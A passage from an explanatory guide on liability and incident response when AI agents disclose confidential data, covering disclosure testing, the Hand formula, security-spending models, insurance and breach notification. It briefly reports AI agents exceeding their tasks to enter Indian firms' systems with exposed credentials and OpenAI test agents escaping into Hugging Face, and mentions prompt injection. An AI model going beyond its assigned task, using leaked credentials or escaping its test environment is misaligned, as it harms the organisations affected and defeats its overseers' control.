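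If none of 300 trials produces a disclosure, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is 3/300, or 1%. For an agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to 20 disclosures a day. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The firm would need 6,000 trials without a disclosure to lower the bound to one a day. A single disclosure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

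The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the test tasks are a random sample of real ones, the system does not change, and the tester notices every disclosure. None of these assumptions holds in real use.

Trials are not independent if the tester reuses the same material. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks on the first run. If every run of every task had carried that risk independently, about 86% of the tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs. Only 46.0% did, which means that some tasks leaked nearly every time and others hardly ever. A tester therefore learns much less from running 30 files ten times each than from running 300 different files once. Repeats are still worth some effort, because over 13% of the tasks did not leak on the first run but did in a later one.

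In real use, one disclosure can also trigger others. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. A firm that averages one disclosure a day might therefore have none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon.

Test tasks tend to be tidier than real ones. In tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 leaked information more often when the user asked it to be thorough, and the rate nearly doubled when the user also listed places to look. A 3/n figure from ordinary tasks doesn't cover prompt injection at all, because an attacker doesn't pick messages at random and can reuse one that works. The firm needs a separate test for prompt injection.

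A new model version, an extra tool or a wider permission can change the disclosure rate, so the firm should repeat the test after each change. The result also depends on how reliably the checker detects disclosures. Fu and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 83% to 91% of items. If the accountants' checker misses 30% of disclosures, 300 trials with none detected give an upper bound of about 1.4% on the disclosure rate, or up to 29 disclosures a day.

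### Writing a test report

A report that gives only a pass mark won't meet the standard of proof in the Bulgarian tax agency ruling. The accountants' report should record:

- the model version, the connected tools, the agent's permissions and the filters, so that a reader can compare the tested system with the one that leaked
- how the firm chose the tasks, how many different files and recipients they involved, and how often it repeated each one
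- who was entitled to each piece of information, in a list that the firm wrote before the test
- how the firm detected disclosures, and how often a person who rechecked a sample disagreed
- every disclosure it found, the upper bound on the rate and the share of tasks that the agent completed properly
- what the firm changed afterwards, who approved the change and the result of the retest

The list of people entitled to receive the information has to be written before the test, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to excuse improper disclosures. The share of completed tasks matters because an agent that refuses every task would have a disclosure rate of zero. American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, so having a person recheck the results to estimate that rate may determine whether the test results are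 admitted.

A report that shows four disclosures, a new limit on recipients and a clean retest will probably persuade a court more than a single perfect score, because it shows that the test could detect disclosures. An outside tester adds credibility, but only with access to the deployer's real settings. American deployers sometimes have a lawyer commission the test in the hope of keeping a bad result privileged, but they may have to waive that privilege to rely on a good result.

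### Ignoring a bad result

In October 2025 the ICO fined two companies in the outsourcing group Capita a total of £14 million, after hackers stole data about 6.6 million people in March 2023. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a regulator can hold old test results against an organisation that did not act on them. Capita had hired testers to try to break into parts of its network. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita received at least three warnings that its administrator accounts lacked proper separation, but did not fix the problem. The hackers used that weakness to move through the network.

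The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) concludes from those warnings that Capita "must have known, or ought to have known" by August 2022 at the latest that the problem remained in parts of the organisation. It adds that leaving a reported risk in place suggests the parent company "had decided to accept the risk". The failure to act on the results also contributed to a breach of the testing duty in Article 32, so a company that runs a test can still break that duty by doing nothing about the results.

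Capita replied that its business units managed their own tests, so nobody could analyse the results together. This defence failed partly because Capita's own policy required the units to send every report to a central security office. A deployer whose sales and legal departments each test their own agents could easily fail to analyse the results together too.

The ignored tests alone do not explain the size of the fine. Capita also took 58 hours to respond properly to a security alert that it aimed to handle within one hour, and the ICO reduced the penalty from a proposed £45 million after Capita made representations and agreed to a settlement. The ICO found that Capita had acted negligently rather than deliberately, even though it had the warnings.

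Suppose the accountants' agent attaches the wrong client's folder in four of 300 test runs in March, the firm changes nothing, and in June the agent sends a client's payroll to the wrong person. The firm can't then claim the mistake was unforeseeable, and the client's lawyers can work out from the firm's own report that it should have expected about 27 such errors in a day of 2,000 tasks. In many American states, a jury may also award punitive damages against a defendant that consciously disregarded a known risk. The firm could have avoided most of this by making the agent save its emails as drafts until a retest found no errors. The words "ought to have known" also apply to firms that don't test at all.

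## Deciding how much to spend on prevention

Holding every email as a draft until the retest would have taken up the accountants' staff time. A court judging whether they were negligent would compare that burden with the harm the delay would have prevented. American lawyers often make this comparison with the Hand formula, which comes from United States v. Carroll Towing Co.

### The Hand formula

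On 3 January 1944 the attendant of the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour and moored in New York Harbor, went ashore. The next afternoon the barge broke loose after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It hit a tanker and began to leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame because the attendant was away.

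Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours because crews were constantly moving barges around a busy wartime harbour and were likely to make mistakes in their haste. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The attendant probably couldn't have stopped the barge from breaking loose, but he could have called for help. Similarly, an employee who watches an agent's log will often be too late to stop the first misdirected email but can still stop the next hundred.

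Read literally, the formula overstates the value of most precautions, because few of them reduce the risk to zero. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (Weil) therefore interprets P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The value of a precaution then depends on which precautions people have already taken. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives the example of an accident with a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $100. It is worth spending $60 to prevent the accident altogether. But if the potential victim has already spent $40 on a precaution that halves the risk, the expected loss is only $50, and the other side no longer has to spend the $60.

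The same arithmetic applies to each precaution when a firm is considering several. If the accountants have already limited each session to one client's folder, checking every attachment by hand will catch fewer mistakes. A company that has spent $2 million on security may still be negligent if it did not turn on a free setting that would have prevented the leak, because the court compares the cost and benefit of that setting, not of the whole programme.

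The test in *Rockwell* is very similar, and Article 32 of the GDPR also lets a controller consider cost. English judges have been less comfortable with considering cost. Weil recalls *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside her home, in which Lord Reid said that the difficulty of taking precautions was irrelevant. He thought that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Later English cases take cost into account, but a claimant could still quote Lord Reid against a firm whose agent can't do its job safely.

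### A model of security spending

The Hand formula can judge one precaution at a time, but a deployer also has to set a budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model for this. A company holds some information that has a probability v of a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and a breach would cost L. (Gordon and Loeb separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds; here v combines them.) In the simplest version of the model, spending z reduces the probability to:

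v / (αz + 1)

α measures how effective the spending is. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 20% chance of a serious disclosure each year, the disclosure would cost $5 million, and α is 0.00001 per dollar. Without any spending, the expected loss is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. The first $100,000 halves the probability to 10%, but halving it again takes another $200,000.

| Total spent a year | Probability of disclosure | Expected loss | Reduction from the last $50,000 |
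|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | |
| $50,000 | 13.3% | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $167,000 |
| $150,000 | 8% | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | 6.7% | $333,000 | $67,000 |
| $250,000 | 5.7% | $286,000 | $48,000 |

The fifth $50,000 saves only about $48,000, so the deployer should stop slightly earlier. To find the exact point, it minimises the sum of its spending and the expected loss that remains, z + vL/(αz + 1). The sum is lowest where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

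αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1, which gives z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

In this example αvL is 10, so the best spend is about $216,000, which reduces the probability of disclosure to 6.3%. Eliminating the remaining expected loss of about $316,000 a year would cost more than that amount. A deployer that compared only total spending with the total reduction in expected loss would get a very different answer, because any budget below $900,000 reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

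Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of formulas, including this one, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limit is easiest to see in their second family, where each further dollar removes the same proportion, k, of the remaining risk. The best spend is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, which peaks at 1/e. The share is small when security is very effective, because a little money is enough, and also when it is hardly effective, because not much is worth buying. For the simple formula in the example the ceiling is 25%, and the deployer spends 21.6%.

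The 37% figure, which Active Cyber (2026) describes as a widely applied benchmark, does not hold in every case. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and requires spending of up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that the 37% ceiling assumes no fixed costs. If a filter has a fixed cost of $150,000, the right budget may be well above 37% of the expected loss, or zero.

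That limit matters for AI agents because their safeguards often come in large steps, which no smooth curve describes well. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a privacy instruction did little, while a filter cut the disclosure rate by more than half. A deployer can still compare the cost of each step with the loss it prevents, but it shouldn't defend a small budget in court by citing the 37% rule.

The model also assumes a single loss that the company can survive. An agent may cause many small disclosures in a year, but the simple formula handles these easily, because 1,000 expected disclosures at $1,000 each produce the same $1 million expected loss and the same best spend. Allowing for a leak that would ruin the company is harder, since Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cares only about average losses. A paint maker whose whole business depends on one paint formula should spend more than the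 model recommends.

Finding the inputs is the hardest part. Tests can give a rough value for v, but a deployer has to estimate α from how much earlier safeguards helped. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) suggests dividing the company's information into sets, estimating the value and vulnerability of each, and adding money to a set until the next $1 million would save less than $1 million. In its invented example, a $100 million set with a 60% chance of a breach receives $4 million. A set of the same value with an 80% chance receives only $3 million, because the example assumes that the first few million reduce the risk faster there.

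Gordon and Loeb's second family implies that some information is too exposed to be worth protecting, such as a planned sale of a business unit that half the industry has heard about. A deployer can accept that conclusion for its own secrets. But the GDPR has no exception for other people's personal data that is expensive to secure, so the deployer may have to keep such data away from the agent.

### When the deployer bears only part of the loss

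So far the deployer has borne the whole $5 million loss. Suppose instead that it expects to pay only 30%, or $1.5 million, and that clients and employees bear the rest. With $1.5 million as L, the same formula gives a best spend for the deployer of about $73,000. The probability of disclosure is then 11.5%, almost twice as high as before. The deployer saves money, but the combined cost to everyone rises by about $118,000 a year.

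A negligence rule can partly correct this, because a firm that takes enough care owes no compensation. If courts set the standard at $216,000, a deployer that spent only $73,000 would also expect to pay about $173,000 a year in compensation, for a total of $246,000, so meeting the standard would be cheaper. In this model, the deployer would choose to be careless only if it expected to pay less than a quarter of the loss. But this depends on courts knowing the right level of care and on victims being able to prove that the deployer fell short of it.

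Even a perfect negligence rule leaves victims with the $316,000 of expected loss that was not worth preventing. Weil argues that this leads to too much risky activity. Suppose the agent brings the deployer $400,000 a year in benefits but costs $532,000 a year, including the losses to others. The deployer would still use it, because the deployer pays only the $216,000 for security. Weil makes a similar point about choosing between types of activity. A court may ask whether someone drove a large car carefully, but rarely whether they should have driven a small one. Similarly, a court may examine how well a firm supervised an agent with access to every mailbox without asking whether a drafting tool would have been enough.

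Strict liability would make the deployer count those losses before it chose the agent. But Weil does not recommend it for every case, partly because victims can also take precautions. If the deployer always paid, a client would have less reason to remove employees' names from a spreadsheet before sending it to the accountants.

A deployer might expect to pay only 30% for several reasons. Some real harm is almost impossible to prove. If an agent discloses a company's bid price and a competitor wins the contract with a slightly lower offer, the company may never be able to show that the leak was the reason. People whose data leaked face a similar problem in American federal courts, which require them to show a concrete harm.

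Other losses are too small for anyone to pursue alone. If the $5 million loss falls equally on 100,000 people, each loses $50, which is less than a lawyer charges for an hour. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains that the Hand formula compares the sum of the burdens with the sum of the expected losses, however many people bear them. But that sum affects the deployer only if enough of those people sue. California's statutory damages and class actions make such suits more likely for some personal data, but there is no equivalent for most confidential information.

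A deployer may also be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up has only $500,000. It can't lose more than that, so from its point of view L is $500,000. That makes αvL equal to 1, and the formula gives a best spend of zero. The start-up would rather risk bankruptcy than pay for any protection, although its agent could cause the same $5 million loss as a large company's.

Many disclosures also go undetected. If victims discover only half of them, the deployer's expected liability falls by half, even if every victim who sues wins in full. This is probably a bigger problem with agents than with hackers, who often reveal a breach by demanding a ransom or selling the data. In Staab and colleagues' tests, most disclosures happened on tasks where the user got what they wanted. In theory, higher damages for the leaks that victims discover could make up for the rest. But American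 trade secret law allows extra damages only for wilful and malicious misappropriation, and misdirected emails are rarely wilful or malicious.

Clients might solve part of the problem without suing if they could choose safer firms. The Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* presents a model in which firms spend too little on security because clients can't see how much they spend. In that model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or shifting losses from clients to firms. For AI agents, a published test by an outside assessor could have some of the same effect if clients understood the results.

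### When precautions cost too much

Liability can also make a deployer spend too much. If statutory damages made it pay twice the actual loss, it would spend about $347,000 in the worked example. The extra spending would prevent some disclosures, but it would cost about $38,000 a year more than it saved. This is less than the $118,000 wasted when the deployer pays only 30% of the loss. However, the comparison leaves out the useful work that a deployer withholds from an agent for fear of liability.

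Uncertainty about the standard can have the same effect. A cautious firm will tend to spend a little more than it thinks the standard requires, because spending slightly too little may leave it paying for the whole leak, while spending slightly too much wastes only the excess. Weil warns that even small errors by courts, equally likely in either direction, can substantially distort how much care firms take.

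Precautions can also harm other people. In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry argues that the usual version of the Hand formula ignores this harm because it counts only the burden on the potential injurer. For example, if a clinic's agent is so cautious that it leaves an allergy out of a referral, the patient bears the risk. Fu and colleagues measured a milder effect, in which a privacy instruction made GPT-5 withhold information that recipients needed. A court that counts the leaks a precaution prevents should also count these harms.

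The best-known judicial argument against excessive precautions comes from a case about aerial photography. In March 1969 DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. Two photographers, hired by someone they refused to name, flew over the unfinished plant and took 16 pictures. DuPont claimed that an expert could work out the process from the pictures. The photographers replied that they had been in public airspace and had not broken any law or breached any confidence.

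Goldberg (1970), in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al*, rejected this defence and let DuPont's claim continue. A roof over the construction site would have been enormously expensive, and the finished building would soon have hidden much of the process. The court was willing to require ordinary fences and roofs, but called "an impenetrable fortress" an unreasonable requirement. Goldberg reasoned that owners would have less reason to invent if they had to pay for protection against every kind of spying.

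The argument applies fairly well to an owner whose secret an outsider steals through a new and ingenious attack on its agent. A rule that secrets lose protection whenever an AI system handles them would be like requiring the roof, because owners would have to give up a very useful tool. The argument is weaker when the attack is well known, because Goldberg protected owners from methods they could not reasonably anticipate or prevent, and prompt injection is no longer one of them. Gershenson and Pope expect that courts may require companies with public-facing AI to test for prompt injection and, where they can, to keep hidden instructions separate from what users see.

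*Christopher* helps even less when the deployer's own agent emails the secret to a customer, because nobody has spied on anyone. The case also does not excuse a deployer that leaks a client's secret, because DuPont, like Rockwell, was protecting its own secrets.

### Whether legal exposure changes behaviour

The models assume that companies respond to the prospect of paying. The best evidence on whether they do comes from laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches, which every American state adopted between 2003 and 2018. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that had not.

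Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce data breaches and identity theft. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in misuse of the data over the longer term. But *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in breaches, especially at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to correct weaknesses in their IT controls.

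Breach counts are hard to interpret partly because a notification law also changes how many breaches become public. If companies suffer fewer breaches but report more of them, the count may stay the same. The finding about executives and controls is useful because it doesn't depend on that count, though a new executive does not guarantee better security. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, points out that only some of the laws let individuals sue, and that they set different thresholds for when a company must notify anyone. An average across all of them could hide a few laws that work well. On this evidence, a duty to notify probably has a modest effect at best.

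The laws may have less effect on AI agents. They mostly cover listed kinds of personal data, so they don't apply when an agent leaks a bid price. A company also can't report a disclosure that it never notices. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) explains that the laws are supposed to work mainly through companies' fear of losing customers. That fear is probably stronger for an accountancy firm with 50 business clients than for a large shop, because a client that trusts the firm with its payroll has more reason to leave than a shopper does.

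Research on lawsuits is better evidence of which companies get sued than of which take care to prevent breaches. In a 2014 study of American federal data breach litigation, Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. A company could conclude that it is cheaper to treat victims well after a breach than to prevent one. Business clients are less likely to be satisfied with credit monitoring, which doesn't help if a secret formula has leaked. They can also afford lawyers, and their contracts often give them a simpler claim.

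Some states instead give legal protection to businesses with good security. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain data breach claims if they maintain a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The appropriate programme depends on the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. Connecticut and Texas have narrower laws that protect qualifying businesses from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

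These statutes reduce the uncertainty that leads cautious firms to overspend, and they give small firms a checklist to follow. But a firm may do only what the checklist requires. The recognised standards mostly predate AI agents, and NIST's work on agent identity is unfinished, so a business could conform to a general framework and still have no test for misdirected emails. A claimant could respond that the frameworks already call for limited access and regular risk assessment, and that an agent with access to every folder doesn't conform to them. The defence is also narrow. Ohio's statute applies to tort claims over personal data, so it would not protect the accountants from a client's contract claim over production costs. There is little evidence so far on whether any of these laws has reduced breaches.

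Insurance could in principle do the same job more precisely. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) quotes the US government's hope that insurers would offer more cover to companies that took preventive measures and base premiums on how well each company protected itself. Without such conditions, insurance weakens the incentive to invest in prevention. Suppose a policy pays for everything above the first $250,000 and costs the same however careful the deployer is. L is then $250,000 and αvL is only 0.5, so the deployer has no financial reason to spend anything on prevention.

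To set a premium that rewards care, an insurer has to estimate how much each safeguard helps. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li explains that this is difficult for AI agents because they leave sparse records of what they did and don't always behave the same way in the same situation. It may also be unclear which policy applies. Li would assign an agent that leaks its login credentials to cyber insurance, and one that sends a settlement offer to the wrong claimant to professional liability insurance. An agent that reveals a client relationship to another company's agent could fall under both.

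Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions have a limited effect on disclosures, because general liability policies mainly cover physical injury and property damage, and many already excluded data breaches. But the policies commonly cover publications that violate someone's privacy, so a deployer whose agent posts a customer's details online could lose that cover. Exclusions in cyber or professional liability policies would be much more serious for a firm like the accountants. A deployer should check those policies for AI exclusions before it connects an agent to client files, and should not assume that a provider's indemnity will cover what the insurance excludes.

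An exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer. This may give a large company more reason to take care, since it can no longer pass the cost of a leak to an insurer that doesn't check its safeguards. It does very little to change the incentives of the start-up with $500,000, which can't pay for a $5 million loss from its own funds with or without the exclusion, and the start-up's clients lose the policy that might have compensated them. A client that can't see how well a small supplier protects its agent can at least ask for proof of insurance before handing over a file.

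## Responding to a disclosure

Responding to a disclosure starts with detecting it. A firm cannot report a disclosure it has not noticed, and even a firm with good insurance can lose its cover by reporting late. The deadlines for telling regulators and clients also tend to run from discovery.

### Noticing the disclosure

AI agents read Indian organisations' confidential records during testing, and none of the organisations noticed. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described the incidents in an October 2026 advisory. According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered live systems using credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories. Each incident was discovered only when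 the model provider reviewed its own activity and reported it. CERT-In named neither the providers nor the organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

These cases show why an intruding agent is hard to detect, since one that logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee at work. They don't show how often companies miss such agents, because CERT-In learned of the cases from the providers, and an organisation that caught an agent by itself might never have been included.

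A deployer can also fail to recognise its own agent's activity. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler dates the escape of OpenAI's test agents to about 9 July 2026 and their intrusion into Hugging Face to 11–13 July. On its account, OpenAI's staff connected the activity to their own tests only on the weekend of 18 July. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The firm recommends a drill in which staff don't know at first that their own system is causing the incident.

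The recipient of a misdirected email is often the first to warn the sender. The accountants therefore need a contact address that a stranger can find, and a receptionist who knows that "I think you sent me someone else's folder" is urgent. They should then search the AI agent's other messages, because the same fault may have affected many other clients.

### Stopping the agent and keeping its records

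Suspending the agent is safer than deleting it, which would stop the emails but might also destroy the best evidence of what happened. Suspension involves disabling the agent's account, cancelling its access tokens (some keep working after a password change), and stopping any scheduled tasks and other copies. OpenAI similarly deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the models involved in the July incident and barred its researchers from using it, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The firm also advises companies to test their off switch before they need it. In the Zoho story, the start-up's agent could apparently still send email after its mistake and used it to apologise.

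Before changing any settings, the deployer should save:

- the standing instructions, the user's prompts and the agent's replies
- every tool call, with its time, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted
- the agent's permissions, filters and model version at the time of the disclosure
- the agent's memory and any human approvals

The record of an agent's permissions is easy to lose because an administrator may tighten them within minutes of the disclosure and overwrite the old settings. Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, insurers and opponents to ask under whose authority the agent acted, what it was permitted to do, and whether the deployer can reconstruct the sequence of events. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for records, because a language model asked afterwards why it sent a file will produce a plausible reason whether or not it is true.

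If the deployer deletes logs after a fixed period, as the AEPD suggests, entries relevant to the disclosure may be deleted automatically within days. The deployer should promptly suspend deletion of those entries and ask its provider to do the same. If the provider stores no inputs or outputs, the deployer's copy will be the only one. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data that it needs for legal claims.

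In American federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can anticipate a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and records are lost that can't be replaced, a judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

If an attacker caused the disclosure, the deployer also has to remove the weakness before restarting the agent. CERT-In described separate cases in which criminals used AI tools against Indian organisations. In these attacks, the time from first entry to final damage fell from days to a few hours, and victims that only partly fixed the problem suffered a second, larger attack within days. After a prompt injection, the deployer should therefore look for the planted instruction in the agent's memory as well as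 in the original document, and replace every credential the agent could read.

### Recovering the information from the recipient

A person, not the agent, should then write to the recipient. The American rule on secrets obtained by accident or mistake binds recipients who know, or have reason to know, that the information is a trade secret and that they received it by mistake, provided this is before a material change of their position. A useful notice therefore states both facts, rather than just asking the recipient to disregard the email.

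Suppose the paint maker's agent sends a customer the confidential formula on Monday. If the paint maker gives notice on Tuesday, the customer can't lawfully use the formula afterwards. If the notice arrives three weeks later, the customer has a good defence if they had no reason to suspect a mistake and have by then spent $200,000 on equipment to make the paint. Merely reading the formula is unlikely to count as a change of position.

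The notice should identify the file without repeating its contents. It should ask the recipient to stop reading, delete every copy, and confirm in writing who saw the file and whether any AI assistant indexed it. The statute doesn't oblige an innocent recipient to answer, so the owner may need a court order if the recipient refuses.

The European directive does not deal clearly with a secret that its lawful owner sends to the wrong person. English law is clearer. In the *Spycatcher* case, Lord Goff said that a passer-by would owe a duty of confidence if they picked up an obviously confidential document that an electric fan had blown out of a window into a crowded street. After *Vestergaard*, the safest course is to make sure the recipient actually knows that the information is confidential.

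Legal documents have their own rules. Suppose a law firm's agent prepares documents for the other side in an American federal lawsuit and includes a letter of legal advice. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the client keeps its privilege if:

1. the disclosure was inadvertent;
2. the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it; and
3. the holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

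Once the firm notifies the opponent, a companion rule of civil procedure requires the opponent to return, set aside or destroy the letter, and not to use it until a judge has resolved the claim. Under the explanatory note to Rule 502, a party that screens documents with advanced analytical software may have taken reasonable steps. That helps the firm, but the drafters had search tools in mind in 2007, and an agent that both selects and sends the documents leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. The note doesn't require a party to recheck everything it has produced, only to follow up obvious signs of an error. A firm can avoid most of the argument over reasonable steps by asking the judge in advance for a Rule 502(d) order, which can preserve privilege however careful the firm was.

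Rule 502(b) covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. If the agent emails the letter to another client, the ordinary law of privilege applies, which varies between states. Under the ABA's Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives the letter should at least tell the sender. In England, a party that inspects a privileged document after an inadvertent disclosure in litigation needs the court's permission to use it.

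### Asking the provider to delete it

If an employee pasted the information into an AI service, the deployer should ask the provider where the text is stored, whether any staff read it, whether it went to other companies, and whether it has entered a training set. The deployer should save its own copy of the conversation before asking for deletion.

Under the GDPR, the deployer can instruct a processor to delete the data, and the processor must in any case delete or return it at the end of the service. Enterprise terms often add a deletion period and a right to written confirmation. On a consumer account, the deployer may have no contract with the provider and has to ask the employee to delete the conversation. Even then, deletion isn't always immediate. In 2025, a court order in The New York Times' copyright suit required OpenAI to keep consumer conversations for several months, including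 ones users had deleted.

Training is harder to undo. A provider can remove a document from the data for its next model, but no method reliably removes one document from a model already trained on it. The deployer can reasonably ask the provider to remove the document from future training data, filter the text from outputs, and share the results of tests that try to extract it. It is unlikely to persuade a provider to retrain a model over one price list. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, starting with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but a deployer can't order this itself.

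### Telling regulators, individuals and clients

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify its regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. This is not required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The United Kingdom has the same rule. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people as well, without undue delay. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report.

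The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first check briefly whether the payroll really went out, but it can wait until after the report to find out why the agent sent it. Article 33 expressly allows the controller to provide information in stages. In June 2026, 149 of the 292 new notifications that the AEPD (2026) received were initial ones, with details to follow. Whether to tell the people affected is a separate decision. In the AEPD's figures for December 2025, 45 notifications stated that the organisation would not inform them.

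In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Regulators can also be slow to report their own breaches. According to apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026), the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, sent a document with other people's personal information to one wrong recipient in April 2025 and notified the breach in September.

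The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach may become longer. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would extend the deadline to 96 hours and, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), revisit which breaches organisations have to report. Talks will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The limit remains 72 hours until a final text applies.

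Which American state's law applies usually depends on where the affected people live, not where the company is. These laws typically apply when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data of a listed kind, such as a name with a Social Security number. Many don't require notice if harm is unlikely. Some states require notice without unreasonable delay, while others set a number of days. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify individuals within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach, with exceptions when police need a delay or the company needs time to work out the scope of the breach. A company that holds data for another must tell the owner immediately.

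Contracts are often stricter than any of these laws. A client's agreement may require notice within 24 hours, cover suspected disclosures, and apply to material that contains no personal data, such as a factory plan. Lawyers also have a professional duty under ABA Formal Opinion 483 (2018) to tell current clients about a breach that involves material client information. Prompt notice also lets the client write to the recipient directly, which matters most when the secret belongs to the client.

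### When only colleagues or a provider saw it

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. The recipient can be someone inside the organisation. If an agent shows the payroll to the whole sales department, that is a breach, and whether the firm has to report it depends on the risk to the employees. The European guidelines accept that a trustworthy recipient who deletes the data can reduce that risk, but a colleague may be more interested in someone's sick leave than a stranger would be. Access logs help a great deal in assessing the risk, because a file that was open to 300 people is a much smaller problem if only two of them read it.

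American state laws are more lenient. They commonly exempt an employee who acquires the data in good faith for the employer's purposes and doesn't misuse it or disclose it further.

A provider that processes data under a proper contract is an authorised recipient, so sending it payroll data is not in itself a breach, but consumer accounts are different. In August 2024 the Dutch regulator reported receiving notifications about employees who had entered personal data into chatbots, including a worker at a doctors' practice who had entered patients' medical data against the practice's rules. It treated such cases as data breaches. Where the organisation's policy allowed the use, the regulator did not call it a breach but said it was often still unlawful. This distinction fits the definition of a breach fairly well, but it oddly favours careless organisations, which have no breach to report if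 they never forbade such use.

### Spain's first notification

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a breach carried out with an AI agent. Its *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes an agent that searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in and then looked on its own for flaws in the application. The flaw it found let it open invoices and modify personal data.

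The agency cautioned that it still had to analyse the facts, which came from the affected organisation. It added that the use of a well-known language model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider, or that the provider had designed the model for attacks. It also noted that a single notification did not establish a statistical trend. The breach may not have been the first of its kind, because a victim sees only the logins and requests and may not realise that software was choosing them.

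The AEPD stresses that a third party used the agent as an instrument in the breach covered by *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026). The article describes the agent as acting on its own, which is true of the steps it took but misleading about who was responsible. The organisation was the victim of someone else's agent, so it could not suspend the agent or read its prompts and had to rely on its own logs. It still has to show that its security was adequate.

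Unlike an organisation attacked by an outsider's AI agent, a deployer whose own agent leaks payroll data has the prompts and can shut the agent down, but it has no outside attacker to blame. A prompt injection has elements of both situations. The AEPD's advice after the Spanish case suits both kinds of incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the AEPD told organisations to name AI attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether procedures built for manual attacks are fast enough.

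### An invented incident, day by day

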